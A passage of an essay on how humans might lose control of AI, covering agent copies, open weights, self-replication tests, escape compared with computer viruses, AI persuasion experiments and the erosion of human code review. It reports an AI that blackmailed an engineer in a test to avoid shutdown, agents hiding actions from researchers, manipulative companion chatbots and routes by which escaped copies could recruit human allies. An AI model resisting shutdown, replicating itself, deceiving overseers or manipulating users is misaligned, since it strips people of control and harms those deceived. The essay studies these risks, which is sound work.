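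In 2023 Hinton told the BBC to imagine 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them learned (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). OpenAI's 10,000 agents instead wrote to each other, like the members of a very large and very fast research institute. They read and write much faster than people do, so they still have an advantage, but it is nowhere near ten-billion-fold.

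When a company trains its next model on data from its users, what copies encountered at work can also reach the weights, though more slowly. OpenAI considered it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from two mathematicians working on related problems had helped to improve its models in this way. If somebody solves continual learning, this could take hours instead of months, and Hinton's argument would apply to all deployed copies. But a copy that somebody had deceived or tampered with could then also pass on what it had learned to all the others.

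### A workforce that grows with the supply of chips

It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI agent as soon as it has a free chip. The number of agents can therefore grow at least as fast as computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a collection of short studies by a research group that tracks AI, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which are better suited to running agents. At that rate, the capacity to run agents doubles every five and a half months.

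Another Epoch study, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if the agents used the most capable models, or billions if they used efficient downloadable ones. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 33 to 171 million agents could work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people working forty hours each, or 4 to 20 percent of the world's labour force.

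But hours are a poor measure of what agents can do. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million, or about 100,000 if a digital worker needs as much computing power as a human brain. Epoch also pointed out that AI systems could not do all the tasks that people do, however much computing power they had. AI systems can do more of those tasks now, but a firm still can't replace a department with computing power alone.

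The Navier–Stokes work shows how quickly a company can redeploy such a workforce. OpenAI had started agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which come from a set of seven famous math questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. When nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents off the other prize problems and gave them that solution to build on. No university could move 10,000 mathematicians to a new problem in an afternoon, and few countries have that many who could do the work.

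The agents were under control. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and OpenAI, which owned the operation, could have stopped it. Having many copies gives whoever directs them a lot of power. The copies become a control problem when nobody can check what they are doing or nobody can stop them.

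### Weights that nobody can recall

Hinton calls digital systems immortal because a model can survive the destruction of every computer it runs on, as long as somebody has stored the weights. Nearly all the most capable models run only on machines that their developers own or rent, and a developer that wants to withdraw such a model can delete it or refuse to run it. Many other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and even if they remove the file from their own website, they can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

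According to Buntz (2024), in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*, people had downloaded models from Meta, then LeCun's employer, hundreds of millions of times by 2024. Hinton called publishing the weights of large models "crazy". Training one can cost more than $100 million, which few criminals could afford, but anyone with the weights can adapt the model, including for cyberattacks, for a tiny fraction of that.

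In October 2026, Epoch estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best models in hacking ability. If the gap stays that size, by summer 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can attack computer networks as well as the leading companies' models can today, and nobody will be able to recall it. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model therefore has about six to seven months to warn people and help them prepare.

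Bengio also worries about how many people have access. In his FAQ he notes that cutting access to a superhuman system by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much, because each additional user is another chance that someone gives it a catastrophic goal or sets it up carelessly. He would have neutral international organisations hold the weights of systems that might become weapons. Publishing the weights permanently gives everyone access to them.

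Still, a model's weights can outlast the danger they pose. Weights on a disk do nothing until someone runs them, and the largest models need machines that most people don't have. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, and a model that was frightening on release may be unremarkable two years later. Polls that Epoch ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident. That is somewhat reassuring, but the polls covered only a few months and asked individuals, while the break-ins that alarmed Bengio in July were at companies.

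### One fault in every copy

Suppose a rare situation gives any AI system a 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake. If a thousand unrelated systems face that situation, about ten will make the mistake, and the other 990 can take over their work. If a thousand copies of one model face it, and the mistake comes from a fault in their shared weights, there is a 99% chance that none of them will make it and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but a hospital system or a power grid can cope with ten failures and not with a thousand at once.

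Copies of ordinary software already fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, because they were all running the same program. The chain of failures Christiano describes, in which a shock pushes one automated system after another into unfamiliar situations, would be worse if many of those systems were copies of each other.

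Copies of an AI model are slightly less uniform than copies of an ordinary program. Developers usually build some randomness into the choice of each word, and users give copies different instructions. OpenAI had its groups of agents try different approaches. Using models from different companies should add more variety, but it adds less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Companies train their models on much the same text by much the same methods, so the models share some faults.

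Bengio and colleagues expect copies to share goals, which would also make a conspiracy easier to hide. A human conspirator has to find people with the same aim and risks approaching someone who will report it. Copies could skip that step, and each could predict fairly well what the others would do without sending messages that could be intercepted. Nobody knows how well present models could do this. But the similarity of copies also makes defence easier, because a developer can learn about all of them by testing one, and can repair every copy it controls by repairing the weights.

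### Can AI systems copy themselves?

So far, people have done the copying. An AI system that could copy itself without help and keep the copies running would be much harder to switch off, and several groups have tested for this ability.

The most detailed test of whether models can copy themselves is RepliBench, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in April 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the task into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there for a long time. They wrote 20 families of tasks covering these parts, with easier and harder versions, and gave them to five leading models in controlled settings. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families,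 and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions alone. The models had the most trouble passing identity checks and setting up robust copies that would keep running for a long time. The researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but that models were improving quickly.

The same institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, though the institute still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Those scores are now a year old and probably understate what current models can do, since models have improved a great deal.

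Scores on separate parts of a task are also a poor guide to success on the whole task. A system with an even chance at each of four parts in a row would complete all four about 6 percent of the time. It would eventually succeed if it could keep trying unnoticed, but not if its first mistake alerted the owner of the computer.

The highest scores come from the least demanding test. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, ten attempts each at starting a separate running copy of themselves. Meta's model succeeded five times and Alibaba's nine. But the models already had access to their own weights on the computer they were running on, so they didn't have to get past any security or pay any bills. Anyone could already copy those two models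 freely, which makes "red line" a strong term for what the researchers found. The result does show that the last technical step, starting a new copy once the weights are available, is easy.

In all these tests the researchers told the models to replicate, so the results don't show whether a model would try without instructions. Hinton thinks one might, because he expects self-preservation to arise as a subgoal. His example is a model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to shut it down, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic had set up as a test. This is evidence that a model can act to preserve itself without anyone training it to, but not of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

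### Why computer viruses haven't brought down the internet

Even if some AI systems did escape and spread, the comparison with computer viruses in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* is a reason not to assume the worst. Conficker, a program that infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards, was still turning up on machines a decade later, yet nearly everyone carried on as before.

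This is reassuring only to the extent that the two cases are similar. A virus does what its author wrote, so once defenders can recognise it, they can block it almost everywhere. Bengio writes in his FAQ that present defences are designed for an attack by a single piece of code that a person has carefully crafted, and that AI could launch many different pieces at once. An escaped AI system could also respond to what the defenders did, which Conficker could not.

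Escaped copies of a leading AI model would be cleverer than a computer virus but, with anything like present hardware, much easier to notice. A virus is tiny and can hide on a home computer for years, using few of its resources. A copy of a leading model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, mostly in data centres whose owners notice when someone uses their machines without paying. Smaller models would be easier to hide but less capable.

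The comparison also distinguishes losing control of some AI systems from losing control of the world, which people often confuse. Escaped copies running on stolen computing power would be permanently outside anyone's control, but people could still control governments, banks and power grids, as they do despite Conficker. For the first loss to lead to the second, the copies would have to take control of things people need, or already control them because people had put them in charge. Whether the copies could together overpower humanity depends on their combined abilities, which can't be determined from their number alone.

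Large numbers also weaken control by making it impossible for people to check the work. OpenAI monitored its agents throughout the Navier–Stokes run, but someone who spent one minute on each of the 2.7 million messages would need about 22 working years to get through them. Any company that wants thorough checks on that scale has to use AI systems for most of the checking, and a monitor that is a copy or close relative of the system it monitors may miss the faults they share.

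### Good AI against bad AI

Relying on AI to check AI is also the usual answer to the fear of rogue systems. The argument is that most copies will belong to people who want them to behave, so well-behaved systems will outnumber the others and restrain them. LeCun expects something like this. Bengio poses two versions of the argument as questions 6 and 7 of his FAQ.

Question 6 is why we should treat AI mainly as a threat when it can also help people resist criminals and rogue systems. Bengio agrees that it can help, for example by detecting new pathogens, strengthening computer networks and tracing fraud. But people can only rely on AI defenders that are themselves safe, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very capable system is safe. Using AI for defence therefore depends on solving the safety problem that it was meant to make less urgent. He wants much more research on safe systems,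 and would not trust them alone to be "a silver bullet protection".

Question 7 is whether governments that limit access to superhuman AI might also reduce the diversity of safe systems that could fight a rogue one. Bengio again accepts that safe systems could do this, as long as they are numerous, varied and of comparable intelligence, and he would restrict only systems that nobody has shown to be safe. He objects that a sudden jump in capability, which he fears most, would leave no comparable systems.

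That reply is strongest where Bostrom's classical argument is strongest, and has little bearing on a world in which no system gets far ahead. The argument from numbers is weaker there too, because AI systems can be copied. A majority of well-behaved systems is reassuring if they are independent, as honest citizens mostly are. If most of them are copies of three or four models, then "most systems are safe" means that three or four training runs went well, and one serious undetected fault could make millions of copies unsafe. Bengio's request for diversity therefore seems more important than his request for numbers. A majority also doesn't help against harms that a single attacker can cause, such as the virus release that Bengio and colleagues describe.

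On the other hand, the defenders have most of the computing power, which Bengio doesn't emphasise. As long as companies and governments own the data centres, they can run many more copies than anyone who has to steal or rent machines in secret. This advantage would last only while people were willing and able to direct those machines against a threat, and while the defending systems did what people told them to.

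Hinton doesn't expect that last condition to hold forever. In the 2025 interview he called for international research institutes to work out how to make the most powerful AI systems benevolent, so that they could keep control of malevolent ones "because we won't be able to". His plan might well prevent a catastrophe, but it would leave control with the benevolent systems, and people would need to have made them benevolent before handing it over.

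## Could AI systems gain power by persuading people?

An AI system that has copied itself onto other people's computers still can't physically stop anyone from unplugging them, but Hinton thinks it could get people to do what it can't do itself. Brown reports that at the 2023 conference where Hinton described copies sharing what they learn, he said that even if AI systems "can't directly pull levers, they can certainly get us to pull levers". Hinton added that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there, apparently referring to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

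Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton predicts AI systems will manipulate the people who want to switch them off, having learned how from Machiavelli and every novel ever written. According to TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, he also has a more mundane explanation. Language models learn by predicting the next word in documents from the web, and they pick up manipulation from the many examples in those documents.

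In his FAQ, Bengio argues that an AI system with a command of language but no robots could get people to act for it by forming a manipulative emotional bond with them or by paying them. He thinks organised criminals would probably do well-paid work without knowing that their employer was an AI. He also notes that some people are very suggestible and believe conspiracy theories far more strongly than the evidence justifies.

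An AI system would not need to persuade everyone to gain power. More than a billion people now use AI chatbots, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If a system won over one in ten thousand of a billion users, it would have 100,000 helpers. Very few of them would work in a data centre or a ministry, so the total makes the argument look stronger than it is, but even a few in the right jobs might be enough. The system wouldn't need a decisive strategic advantage either, since the second-best or tenth-best model can also talk to people.

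Hinton and Bengio claim that AI can change people's opinions, that it can get them to act against their own interests, and that an AI system could hold on to power by doing so. Researchers have tested these three claims to very different degrees.

### Changing people's minds

Much of the best evidence comes from researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, led by Kobi Hackenburg. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had assigned to it, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation,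 agreement rose by 9.4 points in the average version of the experiment. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining everything that made the models more persuasive would raise agreement by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

Conversing with an AI model was more persuasive than reading a 200-word persuasive message by the same model, by 41 percent for one model and 52 percent for another.

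That leaves open whether a skilled person could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with five groups of human persuaders, in experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The table gives the shift in opinion, in points, for the experiments on political issues.

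| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
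| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two further four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best human persuaders could earn £1,000 prizes. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the groups that talked to humans.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since people who believe them have usually heard the objections. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* an experiment in which 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This is encouraging, because it shows that the people Bengio considers suggestible are open to evidence. But as Hackenburg and colleagues note, later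 experiments have shown that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

AI's ability to change people's opinions is therefore about as well established as anything in this field, at least for study participants who are paid to talk with it.

### Size, personal data and information

The 2025 experiments give only modest support to the idea that persuasive power grows steadily with intelligence. If it did, Hinton's worry about systems much smarter than people would follow almost directly. The models tested differed more than ten-thousandfold in the computing power used to train them, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Among models that companies had further trained themselves, the relationship with size was too weak to detect reliably. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed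 by 3.5 points.

Personal data mattered even less. TechRadar quotes Hinton as saying that AI is better than a person at manipulating someone if both can see the target's Facebook page. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the individual, which added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. But their models had only a participant's initial opinion, the reasons for it, and at most nine further facts, such as age and party. A chatbot that someone has confided in every evening for a year would have far more information, and nobody has run the experiment with such a chatbot.

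Models were more persuasive when they gave more information. A model told to argue from facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The results of the 2026 experiments were consistent with this. The AI models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

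The chatbots in these experiments seem to persuade through the quantity of information they give rather than through cunning. This isn't entirely reassuring, because the information need not be true. In the 2025 experiments, 62 percent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it had instructions to use information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were false. Instructing a model to invent facts produced more falsehoods but did not make it more persuasive.

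Extra training for persuasion also worked on small models. It raised the persuasive effect of a downloadable model that might run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A single leading system is therefore unlikely to have a monopoly on persuasion, which fits an argument about many AI systems better than Bostrom's argument about one.

### How long a changed mind stays changed

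A month after the 2025 conversations, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. In the longest follow-up, researchers contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again in September, a median of ten months after their political conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

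These people had mostly gone back to their lives, while a chatbot's users talk to it again and again. Suppose that a conversation shifts someone by 10 points, that 40 percent of any shift survives a month, and that they have one such conversation every month. The total shift just after a conversation would then level off at

$$10 \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots) = \frac{10}{1-0.4} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

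That is a substantial effect, but it is not mind control. With daily conversations, the same calculation gives a total shift larger than the 100-point scale allows, so at some point each further conversation must have less effect. Nobody has measured where that point is. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the most important things to test next, and this is probably the most important one for Hinton's argument.

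### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to AI models leads people to act, which takes more effort than agreeing with a chatbot. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models talk to them for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and pressed the button. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. They also gave slightly more money to the organisation behind the petition.

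There was no detectable correlation between how much a model or instruction changed opinions and how many signatures it collected. Filling a conversation with facts was the best way to change opinions but the least effective of the eight approaches for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who had already supported the cause. An AI system seeking help would thus get it most easily from people already on its side.

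In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children also competed with an AI to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the share of the bonus donated by 6.6 percentage points over a control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 points. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

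The charity kept the money from the first round. Opinions drift back, but people may not be able to undo what they did in the meantime, and this matters a good deal for whether a loss of control could be permanent. If an engineer copied a model's weights onto a public website for the sake of an AI system and regretted it the next month, the engineer could not take them back.

However, signing a petition one already supports or giving pennies to a children's charity isn't against anyone's interests. Google DeepMind researchers came closer to testing harmful persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people towards one of two investment funds, one of two food supplements or one side of a policy debate.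 Some participants talked to the model, and others read cards that were just as one-sided. Afterwards, participants could back their decision with part of a real bonus.

In finance, people who had talked to the AI were more likely than the card readers to change their preferred fund and to stake their bonus on the choice. The effects on policy were smaller, and in health the AI was hardly more effective than the cards. One version was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. The results in India differed from those in the two Western countries on nearly every measure, which is a reason for caution about the many findings from British volunteers alone.

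The researchers also compared a model told to manipulate people with one given only the hidden goal. In the policy conversations, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of the first model's replies and 8.8 percent of the second's, so a model may manipulate people somewhat even without being told to. But the model told to manipulate was usually no more successful, and people's views tended to change less when a model appealed to fear or guilt.

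Even here, the funds and supplements were fictitious and nobody stood to lose more than a small bonus. Experiments of this kind have shown that AI can get people to act when they have little to lose. They will never fully test whether it can get people to act against their interests, because researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into ruining themselves.

### Attachment, and the people who speak up for AI

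AI could also persuade people through the emotional bond Bengio describes, rather than through argument, but there is less good evidence about this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot modelled on popular companion apps, then said goodbye. The chatbot replied to some of them with a manipulative message meant to keep them from leaving. They could leave at any time, but these messages increased how much they kept chatting by up to 14 times. They stayed largely out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. This is a good reason to be wary of companion apps, though getting someone to stay for a few more messages is far from getting them to take the chatbot's side.

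A longer experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more emotionally and to socialise less. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

Outside experiments, some people have already taken the side of an AI system. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. It had written to him that it was afraid of being turned off. Lemoine went to the press and said he had introduced it to a lawyer, and Google dismissed him. In 2025 a Texas businessman and a chatbot he calls Maya founded the United Foundation of AI Rights, whose aims include protecting AI systems from deletion.

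Far more people objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025. Many users wrote that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests, saying that only about one in a thousand users still chose it on a given day.

LaMDA and GPT-4o attracted supporters even though there is no sign that either was trying to recruit anyone, so a system that did try would presumably find some. But the companies got their way in both cases, and a large and passionate group of users achieved at most a six-month delay. Those users were also defending a product that almost nobody considered dangerous. It would be harder to win sympathy for a system that had done something harmful, such as breaking into a bank.

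### Holding on to power

Christiano has described how an AI system might cope with that difficulty. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said in his Hinton Lectures that a system working against a government or a company could "recruit human allies" and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government took drastic action to shut AI systems down, the public might not be able to tell whether AI had caused the emergency, the government was abusing its power, or technology companies were to blame. The AI system could succeed without being popular if it kept its opponents arguing until it was too late to act.

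This scenario is more plausible than one in which an AI system persuades everyone, because governments and technology companies already distrust each other. But nobody has published a study in which an AI system tried to keep control of something important by persuading the people who could take that control away.

The nearest thing to a test is a game from 2002, in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade volunteers who had promised to keep him there to let him out. He succeeded in three of five attempts. But he never published the conversations, the volunteers were his acquaintances from the internet, and the persuader was a human, so the game proves little except that some people who are sure they can't be persuaded are wrong.

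Some evidence bears on a narrower version of the claim, in which an AI system only has to satisfy the people who check its work. Training on human ratings can make models more convincing without making them more correct, as in the experiment that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes. Ma reports that Hinton thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face also conspired to hide what they had done from researchers. Hiding its actions is easier for an AI system than persuading people, and it reduces the need to persuade them.

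### Attention, suspicion and rival persuaders

The weakest point of the persuasion experiments is that researchers paid people to take part. The median political conversation in the 2026 contest lasted 14 minutes, and hardly anyone gives a campaign that much time unpaid. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a March 2025 comparison of chatbot conversations of up to eight minutes with videos of 30 to 60 seconds in which a real person argued the same case. It concludes that chatbots were about as persuasive as ordinary campaign advertising, which reaches voters much more easily. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say of their own results that the long, dense conversations that change minds best may be the hardest to bring about in ordinary life.

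This objection is stronger against a political campaign, which has to find an audience, than against a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom already ask it about politics. Their main protection is that the chatbot's developer can read what it writes and would probably notice if it began to push a cause.

People are also harder to persuade once they know a chatbot's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot in July 2026. Support for the policy it argued for rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label identifying it as an AI. The label made no difference because nearly everyone already knew. A third group saw a notice that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its purpose.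 Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they wanted tougher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

People who had read the chatbot's instructions were harder to persuade, but half of the effect remained. A well-timed warning may also help. According to the literature review in *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), people rarely notice manipulative turns in a conversation, but comply less when warned at the right moment. However, whoever writes the warning has to know what to warn about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had written them, whereas the danger that Hinton and Bengio describe comes from a goal that nobody gave the system and nobody knows about. Since August 2026, European law has required providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which is the kind of notice that made no difference.

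Rivals are a better protection. Nearly every experiment had one persuader and no opponent, but in politics someone usually argues back, and they can now use AI too. If two equally good chatbots argued for opposite positions, most of their effects might cancel out. An AI system trying to stay switched on would face opposing arguments from newspapers, governments, competitors and other AI systems.

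This protection depends on the rivals being independent. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the most persuasive models can tilt any contest by choosing which positions the models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to them. And if several widely used models shared a slight bias against their own replacement, people who asked three of them about it would wrongly think they had received independent advice.

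Owners who earn a living from an AI system already have a reason to keep it running, so the system doesn't need to persuade them. They might not want to hear the case for shutting it down.

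## Why might companies give up control that they could keep?

Companies that keep an AI system running because it is profitable may still stop checking what it does. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues blame competition, because checking takes time and money. An AI system can draft a contract in a minute for very little, while a lawyer needs an hour to read the draft carefully and charges for it. In a simple model, this difference is enough to make checking disappear from an industry even though every firm would rather keep it.

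Suppose two insurers use AI to decide claims and employ people to review the decisions. Each earns 10 million dollars a year. If only one dismisses its reviewers, it can charge less and win customers, so it earns 13 million and its rival earns 5 million. If both dismiss their reviewers, prices fall, neither wins customers from the other, and each earns 8 million. The table gives one insurer's earnings in millions of dollars.

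| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Keep review | 10 | 5 |
| Drop review | 13 | 8 |

An insurer earns 3 million more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, and each earns 8 million instead of the 10 million it would have earned if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The ten banks that would all have preferred human traders were in one too. Promises to keep review don't help, because each insurer would gain by breaking its promise.

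A fine of 4 million for dropping review reverses the result. If its rival keeps review, an insurer now earns 9 million by dropping it and 10 million by keeping it. If its rival drops review, the insurer earns 4 million by dropping it too and 5 million by keeping it, so both insurers keep their reviewers. The argument from competition therefore assumes that nobody enforces such a rule.

It also assumes that insurers lose little when their AI makes mistakes. If going without review gave an insurer a one-in-ten chance each year of a scandal costing it 40 million, the expected loss of 4 million a year would have the same effect as the fine. But if customers bore most of the damage and couldn't sue, the insurer wouldn't have this reason to be cautious.

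Two firms that compete year after year could also give each other a reason to keep review. Suppose each threatens to drop review for good as soon as the other does. A firm that drops it first earns 13 million that year and 8 million a year afterwards, instead of 10 million every year. Dropping it first doesn't pay as long as the firm values next year's money at 60 percent or more of this year's, which most firms do. This works only if each firm can see whether the other is still reviewing, and it is much harder with fifty firms than with two.

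### Why checking gets relatively more expensive

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory around the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing does, but verification depends on human time, and people don't read any faster than they used to. A growing class of tasks therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Using unverified AI for these tasks becomes "privately rational" because each firm keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on others.

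Better AI can give companies more reason to give up control. Suppose that reviewing a decision costs a firm 50 dollars and a mistake costs it 500. If the AI gets one decision in five wrong, reviewing saves about 100 dollars per decision on average, so it is worth the cost. If the AI gets one in fifty wrong, reviewing saves only 10 dollars, and a sensible firm stops. This calculation is correct for ordinary mistakes, but a misaligned system that behaved well while people were watching would build up the same good record.

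Catalini and colleagues think firms may keep checking their AI's work, because they expect trustworthy results to become scarce and therefore valuable. A firm could then earn more by guaranteeing its AI's work than by producing more of it. Similarly, companies pay auditors partly because investors wouldn't otherwise trust their accounts. But the law also requires many of those audits, and lawmakers introduced some of the requirements only after a series of frauds.

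### What has happened to review in software

Software development is the best place to look for evidence, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else and record who checked what. They usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and almost 200,000 pull requests. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human had fallen from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI had risen from about 19 to 84 percent. When humans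 did review changes, they increasingly approved them without comment.

Human review shrank because a manager's target was based on the number of finished pull requests and reviewers ran out of time. Nobody at the company had set out to reduce it, which fits the argument that oversight can decline without anyone wanting it to. But the study doesn't show that competitors were behind the pressure to finish more pull requests. Developers had to undo changes no more often than before, so either the AI reviewers were doing an adequate job, or much of the human review had never caught anything, or the damage takes longer to appear. Either of the first two would be a good reason for a firm to cut human review further.

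The same thing is happening in projects that build AI itself. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests in leading open-source AI projects less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. For accounts that submit large volumes of code, the rate of human review fell from about 50 percent to under 30. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

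Some people openly defend giving up control. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between those who see human review as the bottleneck that stops AI from delivering its promised gains and those who want a person to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, forbids human review of code altogether in its written instructions for AI agents. StrongDM is an extreme case of a company that could still check its code but has decided that doing so isn't worth the money.

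Individual users also give up control. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. In open-source projects, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people write with AI get no explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the program get theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members do.

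Nobody has comparable figures for lending, hiring, purchasing or medicine, so the number of decisions AI makes without review across the economy is unknown. Code is also unusually easy to test automatically, so a firm that stops reading its code may still learn quickly when the code fails, while a bank that stopped reviewing loan decisions might not discover the bad ones for years.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help, as in an oral exam, so that nobody has to read everything. If those people couldn't explain it, work on it would stop until they could. The proposal would change the insurers' game only if every competitor had to submit to it, since an AI company that paused alone would fall behind.

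### Dismissing the customers

Competition can also push firms to replace their workers with AI. In the formal model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces spending on its whole industry's products. The firm keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because its rivals bear the rest.

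Let *s* be what a firm saves by automating one task, *ℓ* the sales that the industry loses as a result, *N* the number of firms, and *k* a measure of how steeply automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. A firm acting in its own interest automates the share on the left. If all the firms could bind themselves to a common policy, they would choose the share on the right:

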